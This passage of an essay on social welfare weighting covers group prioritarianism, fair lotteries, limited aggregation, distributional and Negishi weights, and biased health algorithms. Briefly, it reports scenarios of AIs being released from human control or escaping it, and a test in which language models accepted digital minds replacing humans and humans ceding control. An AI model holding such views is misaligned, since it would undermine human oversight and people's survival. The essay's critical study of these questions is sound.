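One reply is that an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, and that the newly created minds are not better off than if they had never existed. Hong shows that this view has a serious drawback. Suppose that exploiting the environment raises present people's welfare from 100 to 110 but leaves the next generation at 50. If we conserve it instead, different people will be born, with welfare of 100. Exploiting seems clearly worse, yet nobody is worse off because of it, since the people at 50 would not otherwise have existed. On this view, we also cannot say that replacing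 humanity would be bad, only that the two populations are not comparable.

His alternative applies priority to groups instead of individuals. In an earlier draft, which he posted under the initials FSH, the value of an outcome is g(human welfare) + g(digital welfare), where each term contains a whole group's total and g is a curve that flattens as it rises. Let humans get x per cent of resources and digital minds y per cent, and let digital minds be 1,000 times as efficient. With a square root for g, the task is to maximise

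√x + √(1,000y), with x + y = 100.

At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other leaves total welfare unchanged, so 1/√x = √1,000/√y, or y = 1,000x. Humans therefore get about 0.1% and digital minds about 99.9%. The result depends heavily on how quickly the curve flattens. The draft discusses the square root and the logarithm, and the same method gives the other two rows below.

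| Curve applied to each group's total | Human share | Digital minds' share |
|---|---|---|
| Power of 2/3 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |
| Square root | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Power of 1/10 | 32% | 68% |
| Logarithm | 50% | 50% |

So the theory guarantees humans something, but whoever picks the curve decides whether that is half of all resources or a millionth.

The theory also requires someone to choose the groups. If each person is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if humans and digital minds form a single group, it no longer protects humans as such. The draft suggests choosing groups whose membership helps explain large differences in wellbeing. It mentions race and gender as possible examples and excludes features such as the first letter of a surname.

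In the hospital case, if all patients gain equally, the formula favours an even split between the groups' totals for any curve that flattens. Group B has only 20 patients, so the hospital would treat all of them and 30 of the 80 in group A. A patient in A would have a 37.5% chance of treatment, while an equally ill patient in B would be certain of it. The formula fails anonymity, because moving a benefit from one person to another changes the result solely because of their groups. Hong offers examples in which many people would accept this, such as giving a job to the candidate from a historically marginalised group when two candidates are otherwise equal. But to protect humanity, the formula gives up the condition that prevents individuals from being weighted by group.

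### The argument over replacing humans

*Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, uses the utility monster to criticise AI companies. It argues that many people who build AI are total utilitarians or lean that way, and that their view gives no preference to any species. If sentient AIs could get more pleasure per watt than humans, the view would favour giving all resources to the AIs.

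The essay also discusses a compromise in Shulman and Bostrom's paper that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. This reduces total welfare by at most one part in ten thousand, but a strict maximiser has no reason to accept even that loss.

Hendrycks also argues, more practically, that nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to reserve such a share. He imagines voters deciding to limit the power of AIs, and utilitarians releasing the AIs anyway because they expect this to lead to a better future. On this account, a person who doesn't want human extinction could still do great harm by accepting some risk of it for a large enough expected gain.

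The evidence that people at AI companies would do this is thin. The essay relies largely on personal and professional links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but such links do not show what someone would do in Hendrycks's scenario. The essay also cites a guess by one researcher, Andrew Critch, that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than humans.

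A total utilitarian also has strong reasons to keep humans in control. An AI that escaped control might pursue aims unrelated to anyone's welfare, including its own, and it might suffer or not be sentient at all. Defenders of impartiality can add that people have often disliked the principle's implications, as slaveholders did when it implied that slavery was wrong. That is a fair reason not to reject a principle because of one unwelcome result, although being asked to give up slaves is very different from being asked to accept extinction.

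Hendrycks instead proposes "Eigenism", which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This fits how parents feel about their children. It is much less attractive as a rule for public officials, because the weights depend on whose connections count, and people often have closer ties within their own ethnic or religious community. If a hospital director were 1% more connected to patients in A and maximised the weighted sum, A would again get all 50 courses. The director would need a separate duty of impartiality at work, which would still leave open how an impartial official should combine people's interests.

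AI systems may come to advise on such choices. In an exploratory test, *What Futures Do AI Models Want?* (Gundlach, 2026) found that language models' answers were relatively accepting of digital minds replacing biological humans, in some cases even when humans had not chosen it. The models generally accepted humans giving up control over decisions if the gain in welfare was large enough, though the size of the gain needed varied between models. They also generally rejected bargains with rogue AIs, which suggests that a promise of more welfare was not always enough. The test took about two weeks to make and cost less than $20 to run, and a language model helped word the questions. The results justify further study, but they are at most weak evidence of how a model would act with real power.

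The objection from large gainers shows that weighting interests equally does not protect anyone from losing out to a being that benefits more. Someone who thinks humans should not disappear for the sake of a larger total needs either a limit on pursuing that total, such as a welfare floor, or a value besides welfare. The objection does not show that similar interests deserve unequal weight, and the proposals that introduce unequal weights to save humanity would also permit unequal weights between human groups.

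### A coin toss between equal outcomes

Ana and Ben both need a treatment, and there is only enough for one. The outcome is (1, 0) if Ana gets it and (0, 1) if Ben does, so the sums are equal. Peter Diamond (1967), in a comment on Harsanyi's 1955 paper, thought tossing a fair coin for the treatment was better than giving it straight to Ana, because the toss gives Ben "a fair shake".

Harsanyi's axioms do not allow this.

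1. By anonymity, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good.
2. By independence, they stay equally good when we mix an even chance of (1, 0) into both.
3. The first option is then (1, 0) for certain, and the second is a fair toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1). They must be equally good.

Since Diamond accepted that the two outcomes were equally good, his concern for fair chances meant he had to reject independence for social choices. One rule consistent with his view is to calculate each person's expected welfare, take the square roots and add them. Giving the treatment to Ana scores √1 + √0 = 1, while the toss scores √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. This rule satisfies Pareto indifference because it depends only on each person's prospects. By contrast, the egalitarian who preferred the "together" plan in Harsanyi's proof, where Ana and Ben do well or badly at the same time, cares about equal results and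 can keep independence but reject Pareto indifference.

Giving up independence creates a problem of timing. If the coin comes up for Ana, the planner can still choose between (1, 0) for certain and another toss before the nurse hands over the treatment, and she again ranks the toss higher. If she acts on that ranking every time, nobody ever gets treated. Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, suggested the natural answer that Ben has already had his chance. That seems right, but it makes the value of treating Ana depend on what happened beforehand as well as on who gets what.

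Harsanyi rejected Diamond's judgement. In *Nonlinear Social Welfare Functions* (1975), he argued that people who act for others should meet a higher standard of rationality than they do in private life, and he regarded independence as part of that standard. He also compared the circumstances of birth to a lottery in which everyone had already taken part, so a further toss would add nothing. But this second argument would also justify discrimination. A hospital that excluded group B could say that the people it turned away might have been born into group A, and a defender of a caste system could argue the same way.

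Broome kept both the independence axiom and the value of the toss. In *Fairness* (1990), he argued that people have claims to a good, and that fairness requires satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims and the good cannot be divided, a lottery at least gives each of them an equal chance. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he treated the unfairness of being passed over as a harm to that person. If Ana gets the treatment without a toss, Ben goes without it and also suffers an unfairness of size f. The outcome is (1, −f), which sums to 1 − f. After a toss, the sum is 1 whoever wins. The toss is therefore better by f, and the axiom still holds because Ana winning the treatment in a toss is a different outcome from Ana being given it without one.

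This can look like a trick, because describing the outcomes finely enough can rescue any axiom. Broome answered that we should distinguish two outcomes only when the difference gives someone a reason to prefer one to the other, and fairness seems to be such a reason. A technical difficulty remains, because the usual proofs of expected utility require a ranking of every combination of events and outcomes, including a contradictory one in which Ana gets the treatment for certain and it counts as the result of a fair toss.

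Broome's version also lets us calculate how much fairness would have to matter for a lottery to be better in the hospital. Suppose patients in A really gain 1.01 and patients in B gain 1. Giving A all the courses produces 50.5. A lottery among all 100 patients gives each an even chance, so the expected total is 0.5 × (80 × 1.01 + 20 × 1) = 50.4, which is 0.1 less. If being shut out completely is an unfairness of size f for each of B's 20 patients, the lottery is better whenever 20f is greater than 0.1. So f only has to exceed 0.005, a small fraction of the benefit of treatment. But if patients in A gained 2, the totals would be 100 and 90, and f would have to exceed 0.5. Fair chances matter most when claims are nearly equal, and on Broome's account a large difference in benefit can override them.

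Diamond's case shows that fairness matters and that a record of who was treated leaves it out. On Broome's account, a planner can correct this by including unfairness in the sum of welfare. Someone who thinks fairness is not part of anyone's welfare has to treat it as a separate constraint on maximising the sum.

### Whether numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek asked what to do with a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who each need a fifth. He would toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance of survival. Each of the six stands to lose their life, and none of the five would lose more than the one would. Taurek thought that adding up the five's losses gives a total that nobody suffers.

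One can argue for saving the five without adding up benefits across people. By anonymity, saving only the one is as good as saving only the first of the five, because exactly one person lives in each case. By a Pareto premise, saving all five is better than saving only the first, since it is better for four people and worse for none. By transitivity, saving the five is better than saving the one. Anonymity alone would not be enough to reach this conclusion, as Muñoz's voting example showed. Frances Kamm discusses this kind of argument in *Morality, Mortality* (1993).

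Taurek can reject the first step, because he doubted that one of these outcomes could be better except from someone's point of view. A person could take this view of her own choices, but a health minister who took it would have no reason to prefer a vaccine that saves five thousand people to one that saves fifty different people. For a public decision-maker, that seems much worse than having to count the people saved.

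In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) described a contrasting case. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and equipment on his arm is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury will not get worse if the staff wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

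If waiting would cause Jones to lose 100 units of welfare and the interruption would cause each viewer to lose 0.001, someone who adds up welfare will leave him there once there are more than 100,000 viewers, which is a small audience for the World Cup. Many people find this much harder to accept than saving five lives over one, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

The best utilitarian reply is to evaluate the choice before anyone knows who will be in the transmitter room. If everyone watching has a one-in-a-million chance of being in Jones's place, a policy of never interrupting the broadcast gives each of them an expected loss of 0.0001 and spares them a loss of 0.001 if an accident happens. They would all prefer the policy, so Harsanyi's Pareto premise favours it. Anyone who would still rescue Jones has to explain why a policy that offered everyone a better prospect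 does not justify what is now happening to him.

In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve tries to keep what is attractive in both cases. A person's claim is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side, and one then chooses the option with the greatest sum of claims that count. Voorhoeve decides what is strong enough by asking whether a person could permissibly put her own interest first. A viewer could not permissibly leave a stranger in agony to see the rest of a match, so the viewers' claims don't count against Jones's. Someone who would otherwise die could put herself first, so the claims of five people facing death all count against the claim of one.

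Suppose, for example, that a claim counts if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. A clinic can help one of these groups.

| Option | Patients | Strength of each claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a life | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Save hands | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Heal sprained wrists | 500 | 1 | 500 |

The hands win against the life by 200 to 100, because the claims to keep a hand are just strong enough to count. The wrists win against the hands by 500 to 200. But the life wins against the wrists, because claims of 1 are too weak to count against it. Each option loses to another, so pairwise comparisons give no best one.

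When all three options are available, the wrist injuries don't count because a life is at stake, and the clinic saves the hands. Now suppose the patient whose life is at stake dies before the clinic begins. The clinic must then save the wrists instead of the hands, although it was never going to save that patient. Voorhoeve accepts that the right choice can depend on the available options in this way, because he thinks a weak claim can properly count in one comparison and not in another. His explanation makes sense of each comparison on its own, but I doubt it would satisfy the patients who lose their hands because someone else died.

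Patrick Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found another difficulty, which is that adding the same claim to both sides can reverse the decision. If the choice is between preventing 20 sprained wrists and saving one hand, the wrists count and win by 20 to 10. If a life is then added to each side, the two lives should cancel out. But the wrists no longer count, because the largest claim on the other side is now 100, so the side with the hand wins by 110 to 100.

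A limit that seems right in each case can also make everyone worse off over many cases. Suppose a million people each get trapped once, and each rescue interrupts everyone else's match. If the staff always rescue at once, each person avoids a loss of 100 units but loses almost 1,000 to interruptions. A defender of the limit can judge the policy as a whole, since each person's stake in it is large, but she must then tell the staff to leave each victim in the transmitter room.

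The plain sum's freedom from these consistency problems is a serious argument for using it in software that will make many related decisions. Still, Scanlon's case shows a drawback of adding up welfare, which is that trivial gains can outweigh agony. I think the case supports limiting which gains can justify a severe loss, though nobody has found a limit that works as consistently as a sum.

Such a limit would not help group B in the hospital, where claims of 1.01 and 1.00 are both strong enough to count. It would help against digital minds with trivial wishes, because a trillion wishes for someone to press a red button could not outweigh a human life. Against a single utility monster, the fixed threshold of a tenth would make things worse. If the monster's claim were 10,000, human lives at 100 each would not count, however many were at stake. Under the plain sum, 101 lives would outweigh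 the monster's claim. Voorhoeve's own test avoids this problem if a person may put her own life before the monster's pleasure.

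## How scale and weights favour some groups

The choice of unit for measuring welfare can have the same effect as giving some groups a lower weight. A ministry's objective may therefore underweight an ethnic minority, even though hardly anyone designing it would do so openly. The harm a weight does depends partly on what the decision-maker is handing out.

### Divisible and indivisible goods

Suppose a clinic has T litres of a medicine to divide between Ana and Ben, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of the amount they get. With logarithmic utility, doubling the amount always adds the same utility, so each extra litre adds less than the one before. If Ana gets x litres and the weights are a and b, the clinic maximises

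W = a ln x + b ln(T − x).

Giving Ana another drop raises W at the rate a/x, and giving it to Ben raises W at the rate b/(T − x). These rates are equal at the maximum, since otherwise the clinic could raise W by moving a drop from one to the other. So x/(T − x) = a/b, which gives x = aT/(a + b). The same argument works for any number of people, and each person's share is their weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

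If Ana's weight is 1.01 and Ben's is 1.00, and they have 100 litres to share, Ana gets about 50.25 litres and Ben 49.75. In the hospital with 100 patients, the same 1% difference in weight gave group A every course of treatment. Each course goes to someone who hasn't had one, so the fiftieth does as much good as the first, and giving the next course to A always adds more to the weighted total than giving it to B.

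Cases in between depend on how quickly an extra unit loses value. Let η (eta) measure this, so that a person who already has x units values one more at x to the power −η. The logarithm is the case where η = 1. Ana's amount is then (a/b)^(1/η) times Ben's. With a weight of 1.01, she gets 1.01 times as much when η is 1, 2.7 times when η is 0.01, and about 21,000 times when η is 0.001. A 1% bias therefore does little harm when food or money is shared out, but it can decide who gets a transplant. Larger weights matter for divisible goods too, and an ordinary way of measuring benefits produces much larger ones.

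### Money as the scale

Economists who compare the costs and benefits of a policy often measure a gain by willingness to pay, the most that a person would give up to have it. Take two people whose utility is the logarithm of their income. One earns £100,000 and the other £20,000, and a quieter street would give each of them 0.001 units of welfare. Someone with income y would pay up to the amount m at which

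ln y − ln(y − m) = 0.001,

so m is very close to 0.001y. The richer person would pay about £100 and the poorer one about £20. Their welfare gains are identical, but the richer person's gain counts five times as much. For small gains and logarithmic utility, adding up willingness to pay is the same as multiplying everyone's welfare by their income and then adding.

Suppose a council can quieten only one of two streets with the same number of residents, and it chooses the one whose residents are willing to pay more. Residents of the richer street would each gain 0.001 units of welfare and pay about £100, while residents of the poorer street would each gain 0.004 units and pay about £80. The council picks the richer street, although quietening the other would produce four times as much welfare. If most of the town's Bangladeshi families live on the poorer street, the council's objective disadvantages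 them even though it contains no information about ethnicity.

Defenders of the choice usually argue that it leaves room to make everyone better off. The richer residents could pay their poorer neighbours £90 each and still gain, because the quiet is worth £100 to them, and their neighbours would rather have £90 than quiet worth £80. But the council's calculation is the same whether or not anyone pays. Defenders can reply that taxes and benefits are a better way to help people on low incomes than the choice of street. That is a good argument where the tax system actually makes up the difference.

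### Distributional weights in Britain and the United States

The alternative is to multiply each sum of money by a distributional weight that is higher for people with lower incomes. HM Treasury (2026), in *The Green Book 2026*, gives British officials a formula:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3.

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and composition. The exponent in the weights is an estimate of η for income. If that estimate is right, the weights cancel the advantage that willingness to pay gives to the rich and put everyone's welfare on a common scale.

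The estimate matters a good deal. This table assumes a national median of £40,000.

| η | Weight at £20,000 | Weight at £100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.30 | 8.1 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.25 | 11.2 |

If utility is logarithmic, the correct ratio would be 5 and the official formula overcorrects, counting the poorer person's welfare about 1.6 times as much as the richer person's. The Treasury does not use one figure throughout. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and assumes 1.0 when comparing benefits now with benefits to future people, who will probably be richer.

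The formula also uses the median income of a group. If an analyst applies it to an ethnic group with a median of £20,000, a member who earns £100,000 gets a weight of 2.46, while someone outside the group on the same salary might get 0.30. This violates anonymity, but analysts can largely avoid the problem by grouping people into narrow income bands.

Weights are also hard to set for very high and very low incomes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) supports weighting, but notes that academics know little about the value of extra income at these extremes. It therefore applies income thresholds, which it calls arbitrary, and finds that they sometimes noticeably change the result.

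British officials do not have to use weights in every appraisal, but when they do, HM Treasury requires them to show the unweighted figures as well, so a minister can see whether the weights change the answer. The 2026 edition of the Treasury's Green Book took effect in February and replaced all earlier ones. According to the London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the new edition restates the importance of distributional analysis but adds no major new guidance on it. In May the Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) reviewed a method for weighting transport benefits. It considers the complication that benefits can pass into other markets. If a new railway line leads landlords to raise rents, weights based on the passengers' incomes will be wrong.

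The United States tried weighting only briefly. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, the guidance that federal agencies follow when they analyse regulations, for the first time since 2003. The revision gave agencies the option of weights based on the value of extra income (*Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4*, 2023). It covered proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from January 2025 (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The first weighted analysis appeared in the Federal Register in 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Within weeks of the January 2025 date, the Trump administration rescinded the revision and reinstated the 2003 text. In April 2025 the budget director also withdrew the 2023 guidance on federal spending programmes and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement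 of Circular No. A-94*). As of 2026, American agencies therefore have no official formula for weights, unlike British officials.

All these weights convert money into welfare. A government could also give extra weight to the welfare of people who are badly off, as prioritarians propose. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) estimated such weights from the views of people in the United Kingdom. In its example, one policy moves 1,000 people from level 2 of a scale to level 3, and another, at the same cost, moves 1,500 people from level 8 to level 9. The median weights were 100 for an improvement at level 2 and 50 at level 8, so the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000, although the first helps fewer people. Richer households were somewhat more averse to inequality, which one would not expect if people were simply choosing weights that favoured themselves.

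### Negishi weights in climate models

Some models of the economy and the climate calculate the carbon prices that maximise a weighted sum of welfare across world regions. Suppose two regions have equal populations, with incomes of $50,000 and $2,000 per person, and utility is logarithmic. If the regions have equal weights, the weighted sum is highest when their incomes are equal. Maximising it would therefore mean moving $24,000 per person from the richer region to the poorer one, whatever the carbon price.

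Modellers who want to avoid this can set the weights in proportion to existing incomes, here 25 to 1. Because the best shares are proportional to the weights, the existing distribution then becomes the best one. These are called Negishi weights, after the economist Takashi Negishi. A drought that costs everyone in the poorer region 10% of their income reduces each person's utility by as much as a 10% loss would in the richer region, but it gets one twenty-fifth of the weight, so the model is in effect measuring welfare in money again.

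Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, objects that the weights freeze the present distribution of income between regions, and that most people who use the models have hardly heard of the weights. The second complaint is serious because a reader told that a model "maximises global welfare" would not guess that it counts a person in one region 25 times as much as a person in another.

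Defenders of unequal weights say that a model with equal weights is unrealistic, because rich countries won't give away half their income and a carbon price that is right only if they do is poor advice. The economist Brad DeLong, in a *Must-Read* post for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, answers that good policy still gives equal weight to effects on each person's utility, even if no redistribution can happen. A modeller could do this by keeping the weights equal and adding a rule that forbids transfers. The model would then take incomes as they are without treating a poor person's loss as small.

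This looks like the better approach, but it has a drawback. In a model without money transfers, climate policy is used to help poor regions instead, and it may be a clumsy form of aid. The approach also doesn't always imply a higher carbon price in every region, because the cost of cutting emissions in a poor region counts for more too. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) studies the effect of these weights in theory and in a regional model called RICE, and describes the comparative lack of attention to them as surprising. Economists have long known that the results are highly sensitive to the discount rate, which is also a welfare weight, applied to people at different times.

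Negishi weights also fail to separate climate policy from questions of distribution. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) shows that the justified weights depend on property rights, which can range from a right to pollute to a right to be free of pollution. Even if a modeller sets global inequality aside, climate change and climate policy make some regions richer and others poorer. Someone still has to decide whether polluters must compensate victims for the damage or victims must pay polluters to stop.

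A council and a climate modeller can defend the same income-based weights for opposite reasons. The council ignores income because a transfer could compensate those who lose from its choice, while the modeller builds income into the weights because no transfer will happen.

### Rescaling everyone to the same range

Utilities can be added up without using money or income data. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, set each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility at 0 for the worst option and 1 for the best, then add up the results. They derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions for combining individual rankings into a social one. Karni and Weymark use the same 0-to-1 scale. Nobody can gain influence by reporting larger numbers, because everyone's utilities are rescaled to the same range.

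The method favours people who have little at stake. Suppose that on some true common scale, Ana's options run from death to full recovery, a range of 100 units, and Ben's run from a plain hospital room to a comfortable one, a range of 2. One policy gives Ana half of her range, or 50 units, and another gives Ben 60% of his, or 1.2 units. After rescaling, Ben's policy wins by 0.6 to 0.5. Most people would think that Ana has more to lose, and a rule that erases the difference does not give like interests like weight. Someone who doubts that a true common scale exists can reject the example and reasonably see giving everyone the same range as a way to give everyone an equal say.

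Options that nobody chooses can also change the result. Suppose Ana gets 10 units from option X and 0 from option Y, while Ben gets 0 from X and 4 from Y. Rescaling produces a tie. Now a third option, Z, becomes possible, which would give Ana −10 units and Ben 0.

| Option | Ana, rescaled | Ben, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y now wins, although Ana and Ben feel the same about X and Y as before. The threat of Z has widened Ana's range, which halves the weight of her ordinary preferences. If a designer based each person's range on what could actually happen to them, groups exposed to famine or persecution would have less say in everyday decisions than groups who are safe.

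A designer can choose other reference points. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes a more general method that gives a "good" option the value 1 and a "bad" option the value 0, which need not be the best and the worst. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on combining different utility functions, lists several alternatives, such as giving every function the same variance (a measure of how far its values spread around their average). The choice of method affects whose preferences count more. Suppose there are ten outcomes. Ana is content with nine and dreads the tenth, while Ben likes five and dislikes the other five. If their utilities are scaled to the same range, Ana's dread counts as much as Ben's dislike. If they are scaled to the same variance, her dread counts about 1.7 times as much, because her utilities are less spread out than Ben's when the ranges are equal. Neither method measures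 how bad the tenth outcome would be for her.

### Inferring weights from a leader's decisions

An auditor can also work backwards from a decision to the weights it implies. If Ana and Ben have logarithmic utility and a leader gives them 60 and 40 litres of the medicine, the implied weight on Ana's welfare is 1.5 times Ben's. Decisions about indivisible goods reveal less about the weights. A hospital that gives group A all 50 courses when the gains are equal may be weighting A's welfare at 1.0001 or at 100.

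Economists first applied this approach to income taxes. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) traces it to Christiansen's 1977 work and mentions a recent study by Backus and colleagues in which the implied weights were higher for people with high incomes.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, extended the approach to programmes that rank people for a benefit. A programme may put a household near the top because the household would gain a lot or because the programme favours households of that kind. In their model the value of helping a household is

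welfare weight × (value of its measured gains + a fixed value for getting the benefit).

In the model, a household ranked above another has a higher value, apart from random error. If a programme helps Ana before Ben, even though she would gain 1 unit and he would gain 2, her weight must be more than twice his. A ranking of thousands of households contains very many such comparisons, and the economists look for the weights that fit them best.

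Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time. They had good data on who gained from it, because the government had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in 1998 and made the rest wait until 2000. They used data on 6,784 eligible households to estimate how the gains varied between different kinds of household. On average, the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness among young children by 0.165 days per child. It had almost no effect on how many school days children missed.

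They then inferred the weights from the programme's ranking of 7,767 households. In the table, a positive number means the characteristic raises a household's priority or weight. The figures are logarithms, so 0.1 is an increase of roughly 10%. The last column shows how the programme would have ranked households if it had valued the outcomes the same way but given every household equal welfare weight.

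| Characteristic | Priority in the actual ranking | Implied welfare weight | Priority with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 1.987 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.183 |
| Each extra household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | −0.022 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | 0.054 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than similar non-indigenous households, but they also gained much more from the money, especially in consumption. Once the model accounts for those gains, the implied weight on an indigenous household is about 0.84 times that of a similar non-indigenous household, so with equal weights indigenous households would have ranked higher still. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026) concludes that critics who accused the programme of ethnic favouritism would be missing part of the explanation.

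The programme favoured poorer, larger and less educated households. When the government revised its scoring in 2003, the implied weight for indigenous households rose slightly above that of others, to 0.062. This was close to the 0.065 that the economists got from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

The evidence that PROGRESA did not favour indigenous households as much as the ranking suggests is stronger than the evidence that it gave them a lower weight. The main estimate measures consumption in logarithms, which makes a given number of pesos a larger gain for a poorer household. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos, the weight on indigenous households became positive, though it was still small compared with what the ranking alone implied. The weight was also positive when they used only the eligibility list, and when they left consumption out of the calculation.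 The choice of scale therefore affects the audit as well as the policy.

To separate weights from gains, the economists also had to assume that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affected how much the household gained but not how much the programme valued it. They treated any benefit they did not measure as zero or as something the programme did not value. Recipients also shared money with their neighbours, and the economists could not tell from the data whether some groups shared more than others. Because PROGRESA operated only in poor villages, the weights may not hold for Mexico as a whole.

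The implied weights show which values are consistent with the ranking, but they do not prove that the designers intended those values. The designers had no experimental results in 1997, so they may have underestimated how much indigenous households would gain. A government that dislikes the implied weights can change its scoring.

*Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) suggests auditing software in the same way, since any policy based on predictions advances some social preferences. Researchers have also inferred weights from the choices of language models. An auditor must choose which characteristics to include, and leaving out a sensitive one can hide the bias. Björkegren and colleagues warn that if a programme discriminates by race but the auditor's model contains only income, the programme may appear to favour people at a certain income level.

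## How the choice of what to measure favours some groups

A decision-maker who weights everyone equally and uses a common scale can still favour one group by her choice of what to measure. The measure may be a poor proxy that understates another group's needs, an error that better data would correct. Or it may be accurate, and that group may really gain less from the same resources, in which case better data would only confirm the difference.

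### Health spending as a proxy for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used commercial product.

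The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much their care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically picked patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied the scores, claims and medical records from 2013 to 2015 of insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Giving the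 same score to a Black patient with 4.8 conditions and a White patient with 3.8 amounts to counting each of the Black patient's conditions as about 0.79 of one of the White patient's.

This is because health systems spent on average $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transport, demands from jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. In one trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.

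Two obvious checks would not have revealed the problem. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Black patients also did not look under-represented, since they made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off.

To estimate the size of the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase is probably larger than selection by illness alone would produce, because the simulation didn't also move up sick White patients from below the cut-off. In a more practical test, they trained three new versions of the software on the hospital's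 data, each with a different target.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A designer could defend any of these targets, yet the choice nearly doubles the share of Black patients. Doctors did little to correct the bias. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores.

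The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

There is strong evidence that spending understated Black patients' illness. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most from the extra help, but the study did not test this. Even a manager who wanted the programme only to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs than total costs, because these programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies and do not reduce costs overall.

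Researchers have since made this kind of error easier to find. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the least biased target in similar data from only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines which patient characteristics the software in the same case should use. Distance from a clinic, for example, may help predict spending because it keeps people from getting care, so including it could improve the forecast of spending but worsen the ranking by need. Routine practice has changed less, and in 2024 *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for checking health software already in use.

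### Sen's disability case

Even with a perfect measure of welfare, a decision-maker who maximises total welfare may give less to people who are already worse off. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, compared a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Suppose Ana, who is disabled, and Ben, the pleasure-wizard, have £50,000 to share. Ben's utility is the square root of his income, and Ana's is half the square root of hers. Total utility is highest when Ben gets £40,000 and Ana gets £10,000.

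| Rule | Ana's income | Ben's income | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | £25,000 | £25,000 | 79 | 158 | 237 |
| Highest total | £10,000 | £40,000 | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Equal utility | £40,000 | £10,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

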